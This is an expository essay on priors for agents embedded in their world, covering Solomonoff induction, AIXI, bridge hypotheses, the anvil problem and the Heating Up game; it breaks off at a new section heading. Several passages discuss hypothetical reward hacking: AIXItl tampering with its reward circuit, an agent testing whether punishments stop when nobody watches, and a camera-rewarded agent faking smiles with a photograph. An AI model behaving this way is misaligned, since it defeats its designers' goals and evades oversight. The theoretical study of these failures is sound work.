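# Naturalized induction, logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals: approaches to the prior of an agent inside its world

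## The problem of priors and what changes when the reasoner is part of the world

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set and updates these probabilities as data come in, according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. The probabilities it starts with, before it has any data, are called the prior. Bayes' rule does not determine the prior, and the problem of priors is the question of what it should be.

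In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious answer, a single prior over everything a computer program could generate. His construction assumes that the reasoner is outside the world and can observe only a small part of it. Real reasoners are physical objects, so their thinking is part of the world they try to predict. A fairly small group of researchers, many of them at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, have tried to work out what should replace Solomonoff's prior for such reasoners. They disagree about whether to start with the prior itself, uncertainty about mathematics, or the meaning of "what would happen if I acted otherwise".

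### Solomonoff's answer

A reasoner who gives every hypothesis the same prior probability must still choose what to count as a hypothesis, and that choice can determine whether it learns from evidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which someone draws 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white. Indifference over the number of black balls drawn gives every count from 0 to 1,000 the same probability. Indifference over the possible sequences of draws gives nearly all the probability to counts close to 500, because only one sequence is entirely black while more than 10<sup>299</sup> sequences have exactly 500 black balls. After 98 black balls in a row, a reasoner who is indifferent over counts (and over the orders within each count) gives the next ball a 99% chance of being black, while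 one who is indifferent over sequences still gives it 50% and will never learn from the draws. With infinitely many hypotheses, indifference fails under any description, since an equal share for each would be zero.

Solomonoff weighted hypotheses by simplicity instead, and measured simplicity by program length. Write the reasoner's observations as one string of bits, and fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program. Now feed $U$ coin flips in place of a program. Mostly the result is rubbish, but now and then the flips happen to spell out a program that prints something orderly. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

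$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $p$ ranges over programs that make $U$ print $x$, possibly with more after it, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The sum counts only minimal programs, those that would fail to print $x$ if they lost any bits from the end. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. To predict, the reasoner divides: the probability of a 1 after $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. (Strictly, these probabilities can add up to less than one, because some programs print a few bits and then nothing more.)

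Suppose a 10-bit program copies whatever random bits follow it to the output, which makes it the hypothesis "fair coin", and a 13-bit program prints 1s forever. Their prior weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the coin. Each 1 the reasoner sees halves the coin program's weight, because that program had only a 1/2 chance of printing it, and leaves the all-ones program's weight unchanged. Each 1 is therefore one bit of evidence for the longer program. The odds are level after three 1s, 2 to 1 for all-ones after four, and 128 to 1 after ten. A single 0 would rule out the all-ones program. In general, a hypothesis that takes $d$ more bits to write down than its rival needs $d$ bits of evidence in its favour to draw level.

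The main reason to trust this prior is a property that mathematicians call dominance. Up to a constant factor, $M$ equals a weighted average over all computable probability distributions (plus some that a computer can only approximate), where a distribution $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for it. None of the terms in that average is negative, so the total cannot be smaller than any single term:

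$$M(x) \;\geq\; c \cdot 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

with $c$ a constant that does not depend on $x$. Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about forecasting. Score a forecaster by surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who uses $M$ then falls at most $K(\mu)$ bits, plus a constant, behind someone who uses $\mu$. That limit covers the whole of time, on any data whatever, and it holds for every computable $\mu$ at once.

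If the data really do come from $\mu$, there is also a limit on total error, which Solomonoff proved in 1978:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{a \in \{0,1\}} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\leq\; K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

The left side adds up, over all future steps, the expected squared gap between the forecast and the true probability of the next bit. Since the right side is finite, the gap must shrink to zero.

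For a deterministic sequence, the probability that the forecaster wrongly withholds from the next bit, $1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, is never more than $-\ln M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. These logarithmic terms add up to $-\ln M(x_{1:n})$, which by dominance is at most $K \ln 2$, up to an additive constant. So if a deterministic law takes 1,000 bits to write down, the forecaster misplaces a total of at most about 693 units of probability over an infinite future. Most of this error can come early. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a complicated picture of about a million bits that repeats forever. The bound is on the order of a million before the first copy, but very little error remains after it, because the rest of the sequence is simple given what the forecaster has already seen.

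Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes two goals for a universal method. Reliability means doing nearly as well as someone who knows the mechanism behind the data, and optimality means doing nearly as well as any rival method, whatever the data turn out to be. Dominance gives optimality against all computable rivals, but the error bound gives reliability only if a computable process generates the data. This distinction becomes important when the reasoner is part of the world.

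### From prediction to action

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines the same prior with planning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program representing an environment that takes in the agent's actions $a$ and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum is the total Solomonoff weight of the environments that fit a given history. Programs inconsistent with the past drop out of this sum, so learning needs no separate step. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the horizon $m$. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning. At each future step, the agent averages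 over what it might perceive and takes the action with the best average. The outermost arg max returns the action to take now.

The fixed horizon is a flaw. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a button that subtracts 1 point per press, adds 10 points $h$ steps later, and subtracts 100 on the step after that. An AIXI that looks exactly $h$ steps ahead will keep pressing it indefinitely. Still, AIXI is about as good as an agent can be under Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter treat AIXI as a gold standard for artificial intelligence.

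### Two objections to the prior itself

One well-known weakness of the prior, even for a reasoner outside the world, is that it depends on the choice of universal machine $U$. For any string, however intricate, there is some universal machine on which a one-bit program prints it. A reasoner with a badly chosen machine can therefore see a long run of 0s and confidently expect a 1.

Defenders answer that any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. Program lengths then differ between machines by at most a constant, every Solomonoff prior dominates every other, and their predictions converge with probability one as the data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter would like to restrict the choice to "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They admit that no such agreement exists and that picking the most natural reference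 machine would be circular. In practice, they advise putting all background knowledge before the data, because the choice of $U$ matters less for a long string.

The other weakness is that no algorithm computes $M$. To find its value, a reasoner would have to know which programs will eventually print $x$, which would require solving the halting problem. Defenders answer that $M$ is an ideal to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with perfect chess, which is defined by a search of the full game tree that nobody can carry out. They point to practical related methods such as context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over a large but limited class of models.

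Each answer is decent on its own, but together they produce a dilemma, because computable approximations lack the property that makes Solomonoff priors converge. This follows from a diagonal argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a logic of induction, and which Sterkenburg takes as his starting point. For any computable prior $p$, we can build a sequence by checking at each step which bit $p$ favours next and writing down the other one. The sequence is computable because $p$ is. Yet a reasoner who uses $p$ never gives the bit that arrives more than an even chance, and gives the sequence as a whole probability zero.

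So every computable approximation has a blind spot, and two approximations can have different ones. If they do, the convergence theorem no longer covers them, and at least one of the two reasoners must assign positive probability to shared data driving them toward complete disagreement. Keeping the uncomputable prior would preserve convergence, but no physical reasoner can run it. Anyone who uses a computable approximation instead has to accept that the effect of their choice of machine or approximation method may never disappear, however much data they see. One could require all approximations to share the same blind spots, but that would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff set out to avoid.

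The best reply is that a reasoner might hold the Solomonoff prior as its real beliefs and use the approximations only to calculate, much as an engineer uses 3.14 without believing that it is π. This works if a reasoner can have uncomputable beliefs, but it is hard to see what would make that true of a physical system, whose behaviour presumably fits some computable prior just as well. A more modest defence seems safer to me. An average over a limited class of models still predicts about as well as any model in that class, and an approximation of this kind gives up only the claim to be universal.

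### When the reasoner is inside the world

AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor are Cartesian agents, meaning that the theory models them as separate from their environment and connected to it only through input and output channels. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses the buttons and never supposes that the game is simulating him. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. Much of the theory above fails for embedded agents.

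A reasoner that is part of the world needs some hypotheses that describe a world containing it. Soares notes that almost no Turing machine contains any given reasoning algorithm, and that intuitions about what "contains" means here have proved hard to formalize. The problem is sharper for AIXI, whose hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is not lower semicomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment falls outside the agent's hypotheses, and performance guarantees that assume otherwise no longer apply.

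The missing property is a grain of truth, also known as realizability. A prior has it when it gives some positive probability to the process that really generates the data. Dominance does not require it, so a reasoner without it still predicts almost as well as any computable rival. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a reasoner's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of even basic quantities, such as an average, may be arbitrarily wrong. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, also assume a grain of truth. In games the assumption can even be contradictory, since two players of rock-paper-scissors who both play to win cannot both predict the other's move correctly.

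The size of the world is also a problem. Soares shows that if Solomonoff's hypotheses are limited to programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps between observations, the reasoner gives probability zero to its own existence. The reasoner needs more than $t$ steps per observation to run all those programs, so any world that contains it must also run for more than $t$ steps.

Ordinary Bayesian theory leaves out this difficulty by assuming logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. Bayes' rule depends on this assumption because updating on an observation requires knowing how probable each hypothesis made that observation. An embedded reasoner could know the exact laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe and still not know what it will see tomorrow, because it cannot do the calculation. It then has logical uncertainty,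 which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not had time to compute.

Choosing an action is no easier. AIXI can consider any action by feeding it to the program $q$ and looking at the output. An embedded agent's action is an event inside the world, not a separate input to it. If the agent and the world are both deterministic, only one action ever happens, and it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen under the others. Conditional probability does not help an agent that already knows what it will do, because the other actions have probability zero, and conditioning on them gives 0/0.

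In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a lot of computation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys everything if the agent runs too hot. The payoff depends on the heat the agent's thinking gives off as well as on the action it chooses, so no function from actions to rewards can capture it.

The boundary between agent and environment can also move. Nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, whereas a real agent can suffer damage, add a sensor or rewrite part of itself. Soares asks whether a predictor should score better for building new sensors, or for rearranging its surroundings to make them easier to predict. A predictor can do neither in Solomonoff's set-up, which compares forecasts with a fixed stream of bits. A large enough world may also contain copies of the agent,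 and then its observations come in at more than one place.

Researchers have split over which of these problems to tackle first. Work on naturalized induction starts with the prior. It concerns what hypotheses about a world that contains the reasoner should look like, including any bridge hypothesis that links states of that world to the reasoner's perceptions. Work on logical uncertainty, whose best-known result is logical induction, is about what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical claims it has not had time to settle. Work on logical counterfactuals is about what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give. Researchers who extend AIXI try to enlarge its hypotheses until they include the agent, for instance with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. Vanessa Kosoy's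 infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it by using sets of probability distributions and judging its choices by the worst case in the set. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent looks for the whole policy that is best according to its prior, before it updates on anything it has seen.

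## The case for attacking the prior directly

*Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) collects five posts that Rob Bensinger wrote for the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014, working from notes by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger's goal is a method of prediction that treats the reasoner, its data and its outputs as reducible to whatever the reasoner takes the physical world to be made of. He argues that Solomonoff's prior would be the wrong ideal even with unlimited computing power, because its hypotheses only describe sources of data. If he is right, better approximations of that prior will not help, and the work has to begin with a new kind of hypothesis and a prior over such hypotheses.

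### Why a model of the world needs a bridge

Bensinger's example is a toy reasoner called Cai, which sees four coloured fields at a time and has to predict the next four. So far it has seen cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta; then cyan and three yellows; then cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta; then cyan and three yellows again. Cai starts out believing that its world is a three-by-three grid of white, black and grey tiles that change by fixed local laws, and that Cai itself is the black tile in the middle. Nothing acts diagonally, so anything Cai perceives must come from the four tiles that share an edge with it.

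If Cai knew the laws and the present shade of every tile, it could calculate the grid's whole future but could not predict what it would see, because the calculation yields only white, black and grey, and Cai sees cyan, magenta and yellow. Renaming the tiles "cyan", "magenta" and "yellow" would not help, because a tile that Cai supposes to exist is a different thing from a colour it sees, and the claim that one produces the other could be wrong. Cai therefore needs an extra rule, such as that the four fields show its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order, and that black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Bensinger calls such a rule a bridge hypothesis when the reasoner holds it with some probability and can revise it.

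The data do not settle which bridge is right. Bensinger gives two complete hypotheses that fit all four observations:

| | Laws of the grid | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile caught between a white and a grey one turns black. A black tile caught between two white ones turns white, unless a third white tile touches it. | Black looks cyan, white yellow, grey magenta. |
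| Hypothesis B | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Nothing else changes. | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. |

A and B make different predictions about what Cai will see next. A prior based only on the laws would favour B, and one based only on the bridge would favour A, so a reasoner has to weigh both. With no penalty for complicated bridges, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each atom to some elaborate experience. With too large a penalty, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states, since that makes the bridge trivial.

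Bensinger does not give a formula for this prior. The obvious candidate charges for both parts by length:

$$P(x) = \sum_{w}\sum_{b} 2^{-\ell(w)}\,2^{-\ell(b)}\,P(x \mid w, b)$$

Here $w$ is a description of a physical world, $b$ is a bridge, $x$ is the string of perceptions, and $\ell$ is length in bits. Suppose A's laws take 30 bits and its bridge 8, while B's laws take 15 and its bridge 14. B is 9 bits shorter overall, so its prior weight is 512 times A's.

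This candidate raises a difficulty for Bensinger. A world and a bridge together form a program that outputs perceptions, and Solomonoff's prior already dominates every mixture of such programs that a computer can approximate from below. A reasoner using Solomonoff's prior would therefore fall at most a constant number of bits behind Cai, whatever weights Cai's designers had chosen. This means bridge hypotheses can improve forecasts of an endless stream of perceptions only by a limited amount. The case for them has to rest on other tasks, such as predicting that the stream will stop or that something will alter the reasoner's own thinking.

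Bensinger extends the idea to the reasoner's hardware. An artificial reasoner might sense how much memory it is using, which is evidence that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. If it put its own circuits under a microscope and saw transistors at positive and negative voltages, it would still need a bridge hypothesis about which voltage corresponded to a 1 in its own data. Programmers could hard-code this hypothesis, but they are not certain how the reasoner's perceptions arise from physics, and a hypothesis that was correct at first could become wrong once somebody replaced a part.

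### Three symptoms in AIXI

AIXI does have a bridge, but it is a rigid one, in which AIXI's perception at each step is whatever the environment program prints. *The Problem with AIXI*, the last of Bensinger's posts, calls this a bridge axiom. AIXI can consider any program as the source of its data, but it cannot consider hypotheses about which part of that program's internal workings is its own perception or thought. Bensinger traces three kinds of bad behaviour to this limitation.

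The best-known example is the anvil problem. In this thought experiment, someone builds AIXI using an imaginary computer of infinite power and rewards it for scientific discovery. AIXI then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Its hypotheses describe what it might perceive after its hardware is smashed, and Bensinger argues that they give it no serious reason to expect to perceive nothing.

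The second symptom is that AIXI values only its inputs. Bensinger illustrates this with AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. If AIXItl learned enough about its surroundings to find the circuit that registers its rewards, tampering with that circuit would be the most reliable way to get more reward, because the circuit's state predicts reward at least as well as anything else does. Tampering would be the correct choice given AIXItl's goal, even though its designers wanted something else.

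AIXI also has no reason to improve its hardware. It could learn to predict a sensor pointed at its own memory cells, but it would still assume that its future choices will come from correct updating on its present memories. None of its hypotheses has the form "if this chip is replaced, I will think faster" or "if this cell is damaged, I will misremember". It might learn that certain repairs please the programmers, who then press the reward button, and so learn what programmers regard as an improvement.

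Bensinger attributes all three problems to one cause: AIXI's hypotheses describe where its data come from but not the computation that processes the data. More computing power would not add the missing description, so he thinks any approximation of AIXI would have the same fault.

The diagnosis fits the first and third symptoms better than the second. Bensinger accepts that some agents with a Cartesian boundary do not seize their reward channel, and that some agents without a boundary would. Alex Mennen had already proposed a variant of AIXI that keeps Solomonoff's prior but has preferences about the state of the environment program. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) drops rewards and lets AIXI maximize any continuous utility function of its history of actions and percepts. The utility still depends on percepts, but a designer can vary AIXI's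 goals widely without changing its prior.

### Whether a Cartesian learner could work it out

Several commenters replied that the boundary might not matter much in practice. One pointed out that people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and head injuries change how they think. A good enough learner should also be able to build a model of itself from data.

*The Problem with AIXI* discusses this objection in a dialogue between "Rob", who stands for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia proposes a long and careful training period. Engineers would put a magnet next to a fuse, AIXI would see its right arm slow down, and after enough of these barely safe experiments it would have an accurate model of its hardware. The engineers would also lower its reward whenever it did something dangerous.

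Rob answers that such an agent learns only what its programmers think is deadly, so it has no reason to fear a threat that they would fail to notice. A few small punishments near a cliff edge also would not rule out a large reward at the bottom, and a curious Bayesian would jump to find out. And AIXI can see that the punishments come from a person with a hand on a button. A sensible experiment is to approach the cliff when nobody is there, and AIXI will then find that the punishments have stopped.

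Xia also argues from dominance that if naturalized reasoners really predict better, then some program in AIXI's mixture does what they do, and AIXI will come to rely on it. Rob replies that AIXI gives weight to programs according to how well they predicted past perceptions, and that for every program that models its own hardware correctly, there are simpler ones that fit the same past and go wrong only when the hardware changes. Dominance does guarantee that AIXI will predict about as well in total as any such reasoner, as long as its stream of perceptions continues. But it allows a fixed number of bits of error, and one of those errors could be AIXI's prediction about the anvil.

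Another commenter thought that the anvil problem had little to do with dualism, since any learner in a world where one mistake can end the learning needs either supervision or a prior suited to that particular world. This is a good objection, because no reasoner learns from its own death. Bensinger's best answer is that people see others die, suffer brain damage or take hallucinogens, and draw conclusions about a class of minds that includes their own. AIXI could predict all those people accurately and still draw no conclusion about itself, since none of its hypotheses places its own thinking in the same class as theirs. The commenter is right that the anvil problem requires a suitable prior, and Bensinger reasonably suggests that this prior should give a fair amount of weight to the hypothesis that whatever destroys other thinking machines would also destroy the agent.

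### Does AIXI already believe in death?

Xia's simplest patch is to add programs that halt, so that AIXI can expect its perceptions to stop when a program stops producing output. Rob replies that an instruction to halt takes extra bits, and that nothing AIXI has seen can justify them, because it has never observed a halt. The simplest program that fits the past will therefore always be one that continues. He compares AIXI's position to that of someone who, after a terrible morning with the toaster, must estimate how likely the universe is to end if they try to make toast again.

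This reply shows that the simplest program will not halt. But AIXI averages over all the programs that fit its observations, weighting the rewards each one predicts by its probability. If a rule such as "stop when the anvil lands" adds 10 bits, the program with the rule has about a thousandth of the weight of the program without it, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all future reward is a decent reason to leave the anvil alone. If the rule adds 40 bits, the chance is about one in a trillion, and mild curiosity would outweigh it. Neither Rob nor Xia estimates how many bits the rule would add.

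Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI needs no patch. They start from the fact that its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, an environment $\nu$ leaves out

$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where the sum runs over every percept $e$ that could come next. They read this shortfall as the probability of death. An agent that receives no further percept takes no further action, because a policy is a function from histories to actions and the history has stopped. They also prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, the missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering a state that pays zero forever.

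On this reading, whether AIXI avoids death depends on the range chosen for its rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome because it gives zero reward forever, and an agent that knows its true environment will avoid certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If a constant is subtracted to make all the rewards negative, the same agent will kill itself at the first opportunity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift does not change which policy is best.

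The result counts against at least the plainest form of the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own death, but it does not make AIXI prudent. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a "normalized" version that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Suppose the true environment carries a 10% risk of death at every step, and the agent starts with equal confidence in the two. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky one by 0.9, so after 44 steps it favours the safe one by more than 100 to 1, although the real risk has not changed. Only the agent's death would count as evidence for the risky environment, and it cannot update on that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, along the course it actually follows, tends to zero even if the environment is dangerous.

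The one exception is when jumping off a cliff is certain death and every other action is safe. AIXI may then avoid the cliff forever and keep believing that a jump would kill it, because the safe actions never test that belief. This behaviour is fortunate, but it depends on the belief starting with enough weight. The disagreement is again about how much prior probability to give a kind of event that the agent has never experienced.

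The missing probability is also unlikely to have anything to do with anvils. It enters the mixture because no algorithm can sort the programs that will keep printing from those that will get stuck. Wyeth and Hutter say that they know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose to treat it as ignorance, since anything might follow once the hypothesis has stopped making predictions. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among possible continuations. They evaluate a policy by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set, which is close to the central rule of infra-Bayesianism.

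One of their examples shows how much the interpretation can matter. At each step an agent chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

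and the agent should play safe. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation that the rewards allow. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 per step. That adds another 2/3, the risky policy comes to 4/3, and the agent should take the risk.

If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation yields no reward, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings then give every policy the same value. This covers the usual version of AIXI, whose rewards range from 0 to 1. That agent therefore acts the same under either reading, but whether one should say that it believes in death depends heavily on which reading one chooses. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

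### Soares's three questions

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried in 2015 to say exactly what a solution would have to solve. He began by restating Solomonoff's work as a contest with a scoring rule. Let $M$ be a Turing machine that prints bits, $M_t$ its bit at step $t$, and $A_t$ the probability that a predictor $A$ gives to a 1 at that step. The predictor's score against $M$ is

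$$S_M(A) = \sum_t \big[M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t)\big]$$

which is zero for perfect foresight and more negative the more often the bits surprise it. Its overall score weights each machine by simplicity:

$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

where $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify $M$. Solomonoff induction is then the ideal answer to a well-posed question. To pose the corresponding question for a reasoner inside its world, someone has to replace the set of machines, the score and the weights. Soares finds each of these an open problem.

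The set of machines should include only worlds that contain the given algorithm, which again requires a definition of "contain". A permissive enough rule for reading algorithms into physical processes would find any algorithm in Bensinger's apricot. The set must also include the real world. Present physics looks computable to any desired precision, but physics once looked Newtonian, and Soares does not want a definition of ideal learning to depend on the theories of 2015. Commenters on Bensinger's posts had raised the same worry and asked that an artificial reasoner be able to consider that the world is not physical at all. Bensinger doubted that anyone could formalize that kind of open-mindedness, since the designers must at some point decide what counts as a hypothesis.

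A score is hard to define when the world can act on the predictor's internals. If the reasoner also has goals, we must also specify what those goals refer to. Soares imagines an agent that earns reward when smiling faces appear on its camera. A high-scoring agent would put a photograph of a smiling face in front of the lens and keep it there. Soares would prefer to score an agent on what it brings about, such as the amount of diamond in the world, meaning carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The scorer then has to find the carbon atoms inside an arbitrary Turing machine, which may implement physics in which atoms are only a rough approximation.

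In the discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested leaving all this to the designer's choice of value function, which would assign a reward to any history of observations and actions. Soares answered that a function able to take in observations, infer the state of the outside world and count the diamond would be most of an artificial general intelligence. The commenter is right that an agent can only act on what it observes, but the suggestion moves the hard part into a function that nobody knows how to write.

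Soares's last question is how much weight each world should have. The weights should favour simple worlds, as Solomonoff's do, but it is not obvious how to measure the simplicity of a "possible reality" without first specifying what kind of object it is.

He did not expect the answers to be practical, because they would almost certainly be uncomputable, as Solomonoff's was. They would give people a standard for judging programs that do run, just as Solomonoff's problem gave rise to Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a string's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

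### The Heating Up game

Soares's test case for a scoring rule is the box of prizes with a thermometer in it. Taking one prize (action P) pays 1, taking all ten (action X) pays 10, and overheating pays 0. The computation that X requires is reversing a hash, a kind of scrambled code that is very hard to undo. The rules give different rewards for the same action:

| What the agent does | Temperature | Reward |
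|---|---|---|
| Takes P straight away | Cool | 1 |
| Works on the hash, gives up, takes P | Too hot | 0 |
| Works out the hash, does X | Too hot | 0 |
| Has the answer stored in memory, does X | Cool | 10 |

The last two agents see and do the same things, so no environment that receives only the agent's actions can give one of them a reward of 10 and the other 0. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence therefore excludes this game.

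A commenter asked why the agent could not have a heat sensor, whose readings would join its other observations and let it learn which actions go with which temperatures. Soares agreed that an agent with a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure might cope if it had a sensor. He thought AIXItl almost certainly would not, because it runs the same enormous search at every step and cannot consider thinking less. It would presumably learn from the sensor that the box always destroys its prizes. More broadly, he replied that the measure doesn't show how an agent will do once its computation has side effects, since every guarantee about AIXI assumes that its computation has none. A sensor gives the agent better information about heat, but the designer still has no way to tell which agents are good at such games.

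To determine that, the scorer would have to locate the agent in the world and work out what it could have done, which raises the problem of actions the agent does not take again. Whether a clever agent could reverse the hash without overheating also depends on the hardware.

### An agent that its environment computes

Three years earlier, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) had published a measure of intelligence with no boundary between agent and environment. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which could then read and rewrite them, while an outside machine still did the agent's computing. Then they removed the outside machine, so that the environment does the computing as well. The separate channels for actions and observations disappear, because the environment can write anything directly into the agent's memory.

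What remains is a sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ of states of the part of the world that began as the agent. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of the next state, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The best agent is the initial code $\pi_1$ with the highest value among all codes up to some fixed length. The formula contains no maximum over later actions because the programmers make the only choice when they write $\pi_1$.

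Their example is a cellular automaton like Cai's, a grid of cells that change by local rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 at every step on which the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and get out of the gliders' way to keep its heart intact. Such an agent is mortal in the ordinary sense, with no need for missing probability. The Heating Up game also fits this framework, since $\rho$ can make the fate of the box depend on how hard the patch is computing.

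Orseau and Ring's approach lacks an account of the distribution $\rho$. Soares objects that they require $\rho$ to already describe our beliefs about the environment, and so shed little light on naturalized induction. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that "we greatly lack insight into" the distribution, and suggest thinking of it as a universal prior biased by everything people know about the real world. $\rho$ then represents the engineers' beliefs, and the best agent is the code that would do best according to those beliefs. That code may contain no explicit prior of its own. This approach makes sense for their stated purpose of finding an equation whose solution might be a real machine. But the engineers are also physical objects in the world that $\rho$ describes, so they need an answer to the problem of priors for embedded reasoners before they can use the equation.

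The details of an embedded agent's prior matter even when the prior is broad. Orseau and Ring observe that, once the environment contains the agent's code, there is for every agent an environment that gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent 1. No agent can therefore do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run. Solomonoff's predictor can be defended by its dominance property when its weights are questioned. A ranking of embedded agents depends much more heavily on the weights, because there is always a different distribution over environments that would make a particular agent rank poorly.

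The framework also avoids the problem of self-reference. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions has to take account of the calculation itself. Orseau and Ring leave this to the search over initial codes, since the winning code will handle self-reference to whatever extent is best. An engineer who wants to design the code by reasoning has to deal with the problem directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced results by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In the logical model they studied, a naively designed agent can reason its way into putting off an important task forever.

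### The state of the problem in 2015

Near the end of the dialogue, Xia complains that "let's be more naturalistic" is a slogan, not an algorithm. She adds that nobody has shown that a prior over simple worlds and simple bridges gives better results, and that its vagueness may be hiding its flaws. Rob calls this a completely reasonable worry. He is still optimistic because people do not drop anvils on their own heads, so some better way of reasoning must exist. This is thin evidence, because people also inherit a fear of heavy falling objects from ancestors who survived them, and a fear like that could be added to almost any theory of induction.

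Soares did not have a solution either. Asked about an agent whose computation has side effects, he said a set of universes and a rule for embedding agents in them would count as progress. Anyone with a candidate solution could at least test it on the anvil problem and the Heating Up game, and check how it divides the weight between Cai's two hypotheses. But no scoring rule or prior won general acceptance. Some commenters thought updateless decision theory made bridge hypotheses unnecessary. Soares expected any solution to need a theory of logical uncertainty, because an embedded reasoner has to think about a world too large for it to compute. In 2015 he did not think a satisfactory theory existed.

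## The case for starting with uncertainty about mathematics

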